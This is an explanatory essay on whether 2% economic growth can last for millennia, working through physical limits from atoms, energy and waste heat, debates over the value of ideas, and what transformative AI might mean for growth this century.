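# Limits to economic growth and transformative AI: can 2% growth last for millennia, and what follows for this century?

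## Growth rates, doubling times and the argument in outline

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the amount of goods and services that people produce. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. According to a small body of work, growth at this rate cannot continue for another ten thousand years and may not last to the end of this century.

Three people did most to shape the argument. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled human history as a few long eras of steady growth, each far faster than the last, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In a 2009 blog post, *Limits to growth*, he argued that present rates are physically impossible to sustain for ten thousand years. David Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve to twelve thousand years of estimated output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*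 (2020), which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-CEO, used both ideas in *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021) on his blog Cold Takes, where he argued that advanced AI could make the 21st century the most important in human history. Karnofsky also prompted a third major work at Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson's 2021 report on growth. Because these three works are connected, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

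### What the figures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of everything an economy produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world, adjusted for inflation so that a rise in prices alone does not count as growth.

Karnofsky's explainer, *What is Economic Growth?*, uses an imaginary island to distinguish growth in nominal GDP, real GDP and output per person. Ten people produce 10,000 servings of rice and 10,000 of beans, at $10 a serving, for a GDP of $200,000. The next year two more people join them, the harvest rises to 12,000 servings of each, and the islanders print enough money to raise the price to $15 a serving. GDP in dollars rises to $360,000, which is 1.8 times the old figure. Since prices are 1.5 times as high, real output is 1.2 times the old figure, a rise of 20%. The population has also grown by 20%, so output per person is unchanged.

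GWP rises when population grows or when output per person does. Roodman notes that until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and GWP growth was mostly population growth. This pattern flipped only in the last century or so, as families became smaller and living standards rose.

GDP also leaves out unpaid work within families and entertainment that its makers give away. Philip Trammell has a stronger objection. He accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between regions at one moment, and within a region over short periods, but he rejects the common belief that its flaws as an index of progress are minor. A comparison across millennia depends much more on GDP being a good measure than a comparison of this year with last does. So the long record is better evidence of large differences in the pace of growth than of exact rates.

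### Why 2%, and what 2% does

A growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time, the number of years an economy takes to double in size. For a constant annual rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), and for small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a close approximation. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. It is about seven times its original size after a century and about fifty times after two centuries. At 3% it doubles in 23 years and grows nineteenfold in a century.

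The world economy grows faster than 2% a year. GWP in 2019 was $74 trillion (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). By Roodman's figures, that was twice the level of 2000, which implies growth of 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund's latest numbers are a little lower, at 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Advanced economies grew by 2.0% in 2025, while developing ones grew by 4.5%.

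Poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it ends once a country has caught up. The most advanced economies have nobody to copy, so their growth in output per person, or frontier growth, is a better guide to what the whole world could sustain after that. *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky's essay setting out the limits argument, therefore uses 2% rather than the world rate. He checked this guess against American data and got 2.5% a year for 2000–2020, 2.2% for 2010–2020 and 2.05% for 2015–2020. Using 2% is also conservative, since a faster-growing economy would reach any physical limit sooner.

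Karnofsky's figures for the US and the IMF's figures are growth rates for total output, whereas the long-run 2% is a rate per person. Population growth accounts for the difference. Applying 2% to the whole world economy over thousands of years in effect assumes a constant population.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. The yearly additions get larger, but the doubling time stays the same. If the percentage rate rises, the doubling time shrinks and growth is superexponential. In everyday speech "exponential" often means "faster and faster", and the argument depends on distinguishing that meaning from the technical one.

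Two imaginary economies start at size 1 and each take 35 years to double for the first time. One keeps doubling every 35 years. In the other, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Size reached | Year, exponential growth | Year, superexponential growth | Annual growth rate during that doubling, superexponential case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 2% |
| 4 | 70 | 52.5 | 4% |
| 8 | 105 | 61.3 | 8% |
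| 16 | 140 | 65.6 | 17% |
| 32 | 175 | 67.8 | 37% |
| 64 | 210 | 68.9 | 88% |

For the first 35 years the two economies are indistinguishable by size. By year 69 the accelerating one is sixteen times as large as the other. Its doubling times (35 years, then 17.5, then 8.75 and so on) add up to 70 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings, and an infinite economy, by year 70. Growth of this kind, where the rate rises as a power of the economy's size, is called hyperbolic. Superexponential growth doesn't always lead to infinite size in a finite time. An economy whose growth rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year would accelerate forever but still be finite at every date.

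Whether past growth looks steady or accelerating depends on where the chart begins. Karnofsky drew two charts from the same historical series, one starting in 1950 and the other in 5000 BCE. Both have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. World growth since 1950 has mostly stayed between slightly below zero and about 7% a year, without much trend, so the first chart shows a nearly straight line that it seems natural to extend. In the second chart, the seventy years since 1950 take up about 1% of the width, and the line turns almost vertical at the right-hand edge.

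Some of that steepness comes from squeezing the years together. Steady 2% growth since 5000 BCE would also look steep, but it would form a straight line from corner to corner, whereas the real line bends. Roodman puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each), $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output doubled about every 1,300 years on average between the first two dates and about every 30 years between the last two. If output had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been at its 10,000 BCE level in around 1477. Growth must therefore have been far slower than it is now for nearly all of history, and no plausible error in the ancient estimates would change that.

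### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year. At that rate the world economy doubles every 2.6 years and is about fourteen times as large after a decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used the same threshold in their 2023 review of the arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) discusses both works. The threshold is a convention, roughly ten times the present growth rate. Growth of 15% would already double the world economy in five years.

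Transformative AI is a looser idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would do:

- AI that could carry out all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
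- AI that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

None of these requires consciousness, or a machine that can do everything a person can. The wording was even broader by the 2021 essays. *The most important century sequence introduction* uses "transformative" for systems that would bring about a new, qualitatively unfamiliar future.

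Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, instead defined AI as transformative if it drives GWP to grow by 20–30% a year. An AI system that gave one government total surveillance of its citizens might meet Karnofsky's definition but not Cotra's, if GWP kept growing at 3%. So people who forecast transformative AI are not necessarily forecasting explosive growth, though they often have it in mind.

### The argument in four steps

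1. Present growth is historically unusual. The evidence is the long record of population and output, with the weakness that its early figures are reconstructions. The model that Hanson prefers describes it with three eras, in which output doubles about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 among farmers and every 6.3 under industry. (The last figure is the pace at the end of a slow transition; when he wrote, the world economy was partway through it and doubling roughly every 15 years.) Roodman fits one smooth acceleration to it. They disagree about the shape of the past, which matters a great deal for extrapolation, but on either reading a doubling within one lifetime is a recent thing.

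2. Growth at this rate cannot last for many millennia. Here the evidence is arithmetic and physics. By Karnofsky's calculation, 8,200 more years at 2% would leave several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. The weak point is economic rather than physical, because the value of what people produce need not rise in step with the matter they use, and the calculation needs some reason to think that value per atom has a ceiling as well.

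3. The growth rate must therefore change. If a constant 2% is impossible over the long run, this follows by logic and needs no further data. Logic does not pick the direction, though. Growth could fade (stagnation), speed up until it meets its limits (explosion), or end in a catastrophe (collapse). Nor does it supply a date: a limit eight thousand years off is compatible with another thousand years of ordinary growth.

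4. The change may come this century, and AI is the likeliest cause if growth accelerates. This claim carries the most weight and has the least direct support. The evidence for it comes from growth theory, from measurements of what AI has done to the economy so far, and from forecasts of AI itself. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Roodman thinks that if the long pattern continues, another economic explosion will follow, with AI as its most plausible channel.

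Steady growth at the economic frontier is evidence against an acceleration this century. Output per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year for 150 years, and recent data suggest, if anything, a slowdown. This conflicts with the longer trend, in which GWP growth has accelerated over ten thousand years. Davidson points out that, naively extrapolating the long trend, 30% growth should be a few decades away, since growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open which trend deserves more weight. Davidson gives some weight to both, favouring the recent trend for the near future, because its data are better, and the long one for the more distant future. After considering the theory and the objections, he judges explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far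 from certain", and stagnation highly plausible too.

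## How long 2% growth could last: calculations from physics

People have been farming for longer than the 8,200 years in Karnofsky's calculation. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would double about 234 times over that period and reach about 3.3×10^70 times its present size (1.02^8200).

For scale, he estimated the number of atoms in the Milky Way. The highest estimate he found for the galaxy's mass was 4.5 trillion Suns, at about 2×10^30 kilograms each. He treated all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, at 1.67×10^-27 kilograms an atom, which gives 5.4×10^69 atoms. The projected economy would therefore equal about six of today's world economies for each atom.

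The true count is almost certainly lower. Some of the galaxy's atoms are heavier than hydrogen, so the same mass contains fewer atoms. A newer estimate, which Karnofsky also cites, puts the mass at 1.5 trillion Suns. Astronomers think most of this mass is dark matter, which does not consist of atoms.

Karnofsky left out other galaxies because nobody could reach them in time. The same reasoning rules out most of the Milky Way. A traveller at the speed of light would cover only 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years, but the galaxy's centre is some 26,000 light-years away, and the newer mass estimate covers a radius of about 129,000 light-years.

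The calculation is Karnofsky's version of one that Hanson published in 2009. Hanson was arguing with his George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan, who had called his pessimism strange on Econlib (2009) and who doubted that a shortage of atoms could limit economic value. Hanson extrapolated the world economy's actual growth rate, which he estimated at one doubling every fifteen years, over 10,000 years. The economy would grow by a factor of 10^200. Even with all the matter within a million light-years, about 10^70 atoms, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

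He then considered slower growth of one doubling a century, about 0.7% a year. Over a million years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10^3010. It would pass a factor of 10^70 after about 23,000 years.

### How much the constants matter

The atom count could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but this would hardly change the result. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* takes ln *F* / ln(1 + *g*) years to grow by a factor *F*, so each further factor of ten in *F* adds the same number of years, about 116 at 2%. If people learned to get a million times more value out of each atom than Karnofsky's comparison allows, they could keep up 2% growth for about another 700 years.

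Commenters on Karnofsky's essay at the Effective Altruism Forum tried other constants. One replaced the galaxy with the Earth, which has about 10^50 atoms, and found that 2% growth would reach one present-day world economy per atom in 5,813 years. With the 10^57 atoms that Hanson gives for the solar system, the same formula gives about 6,600 years. The galaxy has about 10^20 times as many atoms as the Earth, but using all of them would add only about 2,300 years.

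Another reader objected that atoms are the wrong thing to count, since energy can carry information, and so value, without them. But the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For the galaxy, the limit is about 4×10^106 bits. Growth at 2% would multiply the economy by that number in 12,395 years. Treating this as the deadline assumes that today's entire economy uses a single bit, so the real deadline would come earlier.

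The growth rate matters far more than any of these constants:

| Annual growth | Years to grow 3.3×10^70-fold | Extra years from each further factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16,300 | 231 |
| 2% | 8,200 | 116 |
| 3% | 5,500 | 78 |
| 30% | 620 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 234 | 3.3 |

An economy that doubled every month, an extreme case that Karnofsky also considers, would run into the same limit within twenty years.

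Karnofsky has not proved that value per atom has a ceiling, and he wrote in a follow-up on Cold Takes that he never meant the calculation as a mathematical proof that 2% growth is impossible. The arithmetic does show that even a very high ceiling would not let 2% growth continue indefinitely unless the ceiling itself kept rising by 2% a year.

### Why settling space doesn't help

Settlers could keep adding territory, but it could not keep growing by 2% a year. Suppose they spread out from Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After *t* years they hold a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years, whose volume is proportional to *t*³ and grows at a yearly rate of 3/*t*. That rate is 30% in year 10, 2% in year 150, 0.3% in year 1,000 and less than 0.04% in year 8,200.

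So for the first century and a half, new territory could in principle keep up with a 2% economy. After that, territory would always grow more slowly than the economy. Between year 150 and year 8,200 the sphere would grow about 160,000-fold, while an economy growing at 2% would grow about 10^69-fold. Nearly all of the difference would have to come from getting more value out of the same matter. Cubic growth is also an overestimate, because the Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light-years thick. Once the settlers have passed its upper and lower edges, the number of stars they reach grows more nearly with the square of time, at a rate of 2/*t*.

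Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, derive the same limit from the speed at which a civilisation would have to expand. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.) If a civilisation's energy use grows at a rate *r* a year and it meets the demand by using new stars, its radius has to grow at *r*/3 a year. Its edge would have to move at the speed of light once the radius reaches 3/*r* light-years. That radius is 150 light-years at 2% growth, 100 at 3%, and 10 at 30%, which is not far past the nearest stars.

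Lack of room may not limit growth for the next thousand years or so. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) covers ten imagined futures 1,000 years from now. In all of them, including one where energy use grows by 1% a year, people use much less energy than is available from starlight in the territory they have reached. But growth in these futures is modest, and over several thousand years the light-speed bound can't be avoided without new physics.

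### Energy and waste heat

Atoms set a distant limit because a small economy is nowhere near using them all, but energy runs short much sooner. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, published the best-known calculation of the energy limit in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), on his blog Do the Math. American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy lowered the rate to 2.3% for convenience, because energy use then grows tenfold every century.

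The Do the Math post starts from world energy use of 12 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). After 275 years of growth, people would need solar panels of 20% efficiency on every square metre of land. After 400 years, they would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, which would take perfectly efficient panels across both land and oceans. A shell of panels around the Sun, at the distance of the Earth's orbit, could sustain growth until about year 1,350, but even a shell 4 millimetres thick would use up an Earth's worth of material. Adding the other hundred billion stars in the galaxy, each counted as a Sun, would extend growth by another 1,100 years, to about year 2,450.

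Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (*Nature Physics*, 2022) repeats the calculation starting from 18 terawatts. Raising the starting point by half makes every date less than twenty years earlier. At 2% growth instead of 2.3%, each limit takes about a sixth longer to reach, so energy use would match the Sun's whole output in roughly 1,550 years and the galaxy's in 2,800.

Murphy points out that the galaxy figure is impossible, since light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Nachtrieb and Smith's bound gives a more realistic end point. A reader of Karnofsky's essay found about 7,600 catalogued stars within 150 light-years. If each gave as much energy as the Sun, demand growing at 2% would take all their output about 2,000 years from now, when the frontier would have to move faster than light. The catalogue probably misses many stars, but a tenfold undercount would add only 116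 years.

Fusion wouldn't let 2% growth last much longer. The oceans hold enough deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, to supply more than twenty million times the energy in all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, this would last 25 billion years at the present rate of consumption, but only about 1,000 years if consumption grew by 2% a year.

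An earlier limit applies to any energy that people use on the Earth itself. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In balance, and leaving aside the greenhouse effect,

absorbed sunlight + human energy use = surface area × σ × *T*⁴,

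where *T* is the temperature and σ is a physical constant. At present the human term is about ten thousand times smaller than the sunlight. At a factor of ten per century, the two would be equal in about 400 years. Adding a fixed allowance for greenhouse gases, Murphy finds that the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards.

Long before Murphy's post, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s that heat from human energy use could rival heat from the Sun within two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. Balbi and Lingam (2024) quote him in *Waste Heat and Habitability* and treat the question more carefully. They put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added, so it contributes negligibly to present warming. But they find that if energy use grew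 by only 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay this by about 230 years at the same growth rate.

Solar power would still add some heat, because panels absorb light that the ground and clouds would have reflected, as Balbi and Lingam point out. A perfectly black panel that replaced an average patch of the Earth would add extra heat equal to 30% of the energy it collected. The rest of that energy would have warmed the Earth anyway. Their model is crude, with one average temperature for the whole planet, but errors in it have little effect on the dates. As with the atoms, the time that steady growth takes to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of that limit.

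Moving energy-intensive work off the planet would extend the limit from a few centuries to the 1,300 to 1,600 years allowed by the Sun's energy output. That is still far short of 8,200 years.

### When energy and output grow at different rates

Murphy's dates are for growth in energy use, but economic output can grow by 2% a year without energy use growing as fast. By his figures, energy use has grown by about 2% a year while the energy needed per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year, so output has grown by roughly 3% a year. If that 1% improvement continued forever, output could grow by 2% a year with energy use growing by 1%. Energy use would then take about 3,100 years to reach the Sun's total power output.

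Murphy doubts that energy efficiency can keep improving. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. He expects less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. In an economy growing at 2%, even a tenfold improvement would delay the limit only once, by 116 years. People might still keep finding valuable things to do that need hardly any energy, and the more they can, the less his dates constrain GDP. Karnofsky and Hanson assume a ceiling on value per atom rather than a link between energy and output, so their limit comes later and is harder to escape by saving energy.

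Energy use may not be growing exponentially. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that it would grow by 1% a year, and calculated that humanity would use the Sun's entire output in 3,200 years and the galaxy's in 5,800. Gurovich (2026), in the preprint *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tests whether growth is exponential using world data for 1965–2024. He finds that an exponential curve growing by 2.0% a year and a straight line rising by 0.24 terawatts a year fit the data equally well.

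The choice between them makes an enormous difference in the long run. On the straight line, energy use would take more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe to match the Sun's output. The straight line also implies that energy growth has already fallen to about 1.2% a year and will keep falling. Sixty years of data aren't enough to decide between them. Murphy too sees signs of a slowdown over the last fifty years. His calculation is meant to show that past growth rates can't continue, not to suggest that anyone will cover the oceans in solar panels.

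### Naudé's estimates for industrial civilisation

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026), a preliminary paper published by the IZA network of labour economists, uses some of this physics to estimate how long industrial civilisation has left. Naudé likens the Industrial Revolution to a cancer, which appears only after several unlikely steps and then grows until it kills its host. His time estimates come from three separate calculations, none of which depends on the number of steps. His headline figures are less reliable than they appear.

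The 900-year estimate comes from the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If there is an even chance that more than half of all people have already been born, there is the same chance that fewer than another 117 billion will follow. At 134 million births a year, that many births would take 873 years. The result depends heavily on future birth rates, and Naudé notes that if the world's population falls to 2.9 billion by 2200 and stays there, the same reasoning gives about 3,500 years. Both figures estimate when humanity will die out, and growth could stop long before then.

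For industrial civilisation, Naudé uses a related method from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If the present is a random moment in something's life, there is a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Naudé dates the start of industry to 1700, which makes it 326 years old and gives it between 8 and about 13,000 more years. This range excludes very little. The method also uses no information about industry except its age, so it would give the same answer for anything else that began in 1700.

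The thermodynamic estimate comes from Murphy, who calculates that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 414 years. In his conclusion, Naudé says that economic growth of 1.8% would reach its limit in 400 years, but his calculation uses energy growth of 2.3%. At 1.8%, reaching the limit would take about 520 years.

Naudé calculates how soon growth driven by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would boil the oceans. He supposes that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast, at 31.5%. The oceans would boil once human energy use had risen about 12,000-fold, to 220,000 terawatts, which would take 30 years at that rate. Naudé gives both 26 and 30 years in different places, but the lower figure is a mistake, because he divides by 35% instead of 31.5%.

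The factor of nine-tenths is the weakest part of the calculation. Naudé describes it as a correlation between output and energy, but two quantities can be almost perfectly correlated while one grows half as fast as the other. If energy use grew half as fast as output, the oceans would boil after 54 years instead of 30. He also has to assume that 35% growth continues for decades on a planet becoming too hot to live on, and that all the energy is used at its surface. Dropping the last assumption only delays the limit, because energy demand growing at 31.5% a year would exceed the Sun's entire output in about 97 years.

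## Can economic value grow without more matter or energy?

A smartphone replaces a camera, a music player, an alarm clock and paper maps, and contains far less material than those items combined. Examples like this support the strongest objection to the atom calculation. Economic output is the total value of goods and services, and no law of physics fixes how much people will pay for a gram of matter. If people keep finding better uses for the same atoms, the number of atoms may not limit growth.

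In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, compares an economy to a kitchen. Cooks who only made more of the same dishes would eventually run out of ingredients. Romer argues that growth comes from better recipes, which get more value out of each unit of raw material. Many of these improvements are small. For example, when coffee shops switched to cups that all take the same size of lid, they had fewer kinds of lid to store and could serve customers a little faster.

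### The supply of new ideas

Romer thinks people consistently underestimate how many recipes they have yet to discover. His example is mixing four of the hundred or so chemical elements in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10. There are 13.5 billion such mixtures, and laboratories testing a thousand a day would need 37,000 years to try them all. Romer himself gives 330 billion mixtures and nearly a million years, because he counts each set of four elements 24 times, once for every order in which one could list them. Both counts leave out differences in temperature and pressure and every mixture of five or more elements.

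It also leaves out structure. Romer points out that a cow is a chemical refinery, smaller than a car, that turns grass into milk, repairs itself and builds its own replacements. In an updated version of the article, *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth*, he says readers told him it helped them understand why unlimited growth is possible with finite resources.

A huge number of possible recipes doesn't guarantee many good ones. At an early seminar on these calculations, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones (2022) tells this story in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and works out how fast the best recipe improves as people try more recipes.

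He supposes that each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and that people use only the best recipe they have found. After *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. How far the record rises depends on how common extremely good recipes are. If productivity follows an exponential distribution, in which they are very rare, the best of *K* draws grows only in proportion to log *K*. The best of a million recipes is then twice as good as the best of a thousand, and the best of 10^70 is about 23 times as good. If extremely good recipes are more common, as in a Pareto distribution, the best one improves much faster, as a power of *K*. If the distribution has a maximum, productivity can't exceed it, however many recipes people try.

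Growth can still be exponential when good recipes are very rare, but people have to try recipes at an enormous rate. Since each of *N* ingredients can be either in or out of a recipe, there are 2^*N* combinations. The logarithm of 2^*N* is proportional to *N*, so in the exponential case the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If people explore 2% more ingredients each year, productivity rises by 2% a year. In Jones's model they can sustain this only because the number of researchers also grows exponentially, which requires more matter. Martin Weitzman had argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to process new ideas into usable form, more than their ability to generate them.

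Inventors do seem to work by recombination. Jones cites research finding that about half of American patents from the 1800s combined older technologies in a new way, as do more than three-quarters of recent ones. But we can't tell from two centuries of patents how good the best recipe among 10^70 would be.

### Karnofsky's follow-up

Karnofsky answers the objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He first concedes that such an economy is conceivable, without anyone having to pack a world economy into each atom. Suppose someone invented an experience that people valued at $10^85 in today's money. The world now produces a little under $10^14 a year, so one person buying the experience would make the economy about 10^71 times its present size, using only the 10^28 or so atoms in a human body.

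It is hard to make sense of valuing anything that highly. If the experience is worth 10^71 world economies, a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it is worth one world economy. Karnofsky assumes that people value their own lives at not much more than a year of world output. Anyone who weighed outcomes strictly by their odds should then accept near-certain death in return for that chance. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all took the gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they all died. He admits that the assumption about risk is doubtful. Someone might refuse the gamble and yet pay for the experience with resources that could have saved a vast number of other people.

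Karnofsky then tries to build a huge economy out of more familiar experiences. He supposes, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A "perfect year" made of such seconds would be worth about 3×10^7 world economies. (He writes 3×10^8, but a year has only about 32 million seconds.) If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the economy would be 3×10^77 times its current size, and 2% growth would reach that level in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years of the same growth, each of those people would have to be having a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

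Karnofsky treats the value he gives to the best second as an upper limit, because the world economy that year included it. This isn't quite right, since GDP includes only what people pay for. But even if the second were worth a million times more, that would delay the date by only 700 years.

Karnofsky thinks 2% growth over such a period is improbable, though not impossible, partly because people could produce experiences that good only after learning what makes an experience valuable and how to arrange matter to provide it. Once they knew that, he would expect them to rearrange the available matter quickly and come close to the maximum, not to improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. This is a guess about how the discoveries would arrive, and they might come slowly. Still, the only reason he sees to expect steady 2% growth is a trend that is a couple of hundred years old.

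### What kind of limit the argument needs

Three claims are easy to confuse: matter has a finite number of possible arrangements, it has too few of them, and there is a limit to how much people can value any arrangement.

Physics gives good reason to think the number of possible states is finite. Sandberg and Manheim calculate in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that the space humanity could reach in the next 100,000 years could store at most 10^134 bits. A memory of that size has 2^(10^134) possible states. If value could rise in proportion to the number of states, 2% growth could continue for about 3.5×10^135 years. A finite limit therefore rules out endless growth, but it doesn't by itself rule out growth for the next ten thousand or even ten billion years.

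The argument also holds if possibilities are abundant. Romer is right that people won't run out of arrangements to try, but the number of arrangements doesn't measure their value. A computer with ten times as much memory has exponentially more possible states, but nobody would pay exponentially more for it.

Karnofsky's argument depends on valuation being bounded, meaning that no arrangement of matter within reach could be worth more than some fixed multiple of today's economy. That multiple can be extremely large. Sandberg and Manheim imagine turning the galaxy's entire mass into 4×10^40 people, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year. At 2% annual growth, today's economy would reach even that size in about 14,700 years.

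Whether such a ceiling exists is harder to settle. Sandberg and Manheim argue that value must be finite because the beings who value things are physical systems with a limited capacity to tell outcomes apart. But that limit is far higher than the economic limits they calculate, so we can't use it to estimate when growth would end.

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay tried to derive a lower ceiling from people's choices about risk. Most people would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than pay $1,000, which puts the value of their own life below $1 billion. Hardly anyone would take a gamble with a 999,999 in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth, whatever the prize for winning. If the death of ten billion people is at most ten billion times as bad as one's own, no prize can be worth more than about $10^25 to anyone. Another reader replied that people pay more to avoid risk as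 they get richer, so the ceiling would rise along with the economy. Any ceiling in dollars depends on what a dollar will be worth thousands of years from now.

### What real growth measures over long periods

Karnofsky sets this problem aside. By 2% growth he means 2% more each year of whatever makes today's output valuable, which he calls "really real growth". GDP statistics measure something narrower. To compare output in two years, statisticians add up different goods, weighting each by its price. Relative prices change little from one year to the next, but over long periods the choice of prices can determine how much growth the statisticians find.

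In a hypothetical economy, a fixed workforce produces only computing and meals. People spend 10% of their income on computing and 90% on meals. Cooking never improves, but computing gets cheaper as fast as computer memory did for Romer, who paid $1,000 per million transistors in 1985 and less than $10 in 2005. After each hundredfold fall in price, people buy only about ten times as much computing, because they have limited use for it, so their spending on it drops to about a tenth of its previous level.

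Total output grows at the average of the two goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. In this economy, the price of computing falls at a continuously compounded rate of about 23% a year, and total growth equals that rate multiplied by computing's share of spending.

| Year | Price of computing | Computing's share of spending | Annual growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 10% | 2.3% |
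| 20 | $10 | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| 40 | 10 cents | 0.11% | 0.026% |
| 60 | 0.1 cents | 0.011% | 0.0026% |

Computing keeps improving at the same pace forever, but the economy never grows by more than 23% in total. (In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is one half.) If people always spent 10% of their income on computing instead, the same technology would give 2.3% growth a year forever. Constant improvement in one good can sustain growth only if demand for that good keeps rising fast enough.

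These figures come from updating the prices continuously. A single fixed set of prices gives very different results. After sixty years, people in this economy consume 1,111 times as much computing as at the start and 11% more meals. At the original prices, output has grown 112-fold, but at the final prices it has grown by 11%.

New goods add another difficulty. Antibiotics had no price in 10,000 BCE because nobody could buy them. Statisticians get around this by comparing each year with the next, when nearly all the goods are the same, and multiplying the results together. This gives a figure for any two dates, but over several thousand years the figure may not correspond to any choice a person could make. For example, nobody could trade $10^85 worth of today's goods for Karnofsky's imaginary experience, because the galaxy couldn't hold that many goods.

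So the atom calculation is a poor guide to GDP statistics in 8,000 years. Measured growth could fade while technology kept improving, as in the two-good economy. It could also continue while adding less and less to people's lives. These problems don't refute Karnofsky's claim about value itself, but that claim holds only if it is meaningful to say that one economy is 10^70 times as valuable as another.

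### Can energy become a negligible expense?

Murphy accepts that money isn't bound by the laws of physics, but he argues that economic growth must end soon after growth in energy use does. He first made the argument in two blog posts, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, which reconstructs a dinner conversation, and *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). The latter attributes the part of economic growth that exceeds energy growth to efficiency gains and "everything else", such as finance and other services that don't directly depend on energy.

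In his *Nature Physics* article, Murphy considers an economy in which the supply of energy, food and materials stops growing when physical goods make up half of output, while total output keeps growing tenfold every century. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Murphy finds this absurd, because things that everyone needs and nobody can produce more of would become almost free, and one person could buy them all and then raise the price. He concludes that their share must eventually stop falling, and that growth must then stop too. If the share could never fall below a quarter, for example, the economy could at most double after reaching the physical limit, which would take thirty years at his growth rate.

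In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, Hanson summarises Murphy's argument as the claim that the economy can't grow exponentially if any small but necessary part of it fails to grow. Stated that generally, the claim is arithmetically wrong, because the sum of a constant and an exponentially growing quantity has a growth rate that approaches that of the growing part. The physical goods in Murphy's example also don't become free. Total real spending on them stays constant while incomes rise. If eight billion people had equal incomes, it would take about 960 years before one person could afford the whole supply.

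Murphy's argument about scarcity is stronger. As people get richer, they will bid up the price of a fixed supply of energy, especially if they can't easily replace it with other things. In the two-good economy, computing is a poor substitute for meals, so meals take up a growing share of spending and growth almost stops. Murphy's conclusion is right if energy is like meals, but if people readily switch to things that need very little energy, energy's share of spending can keep shrinking and output can keep growing.

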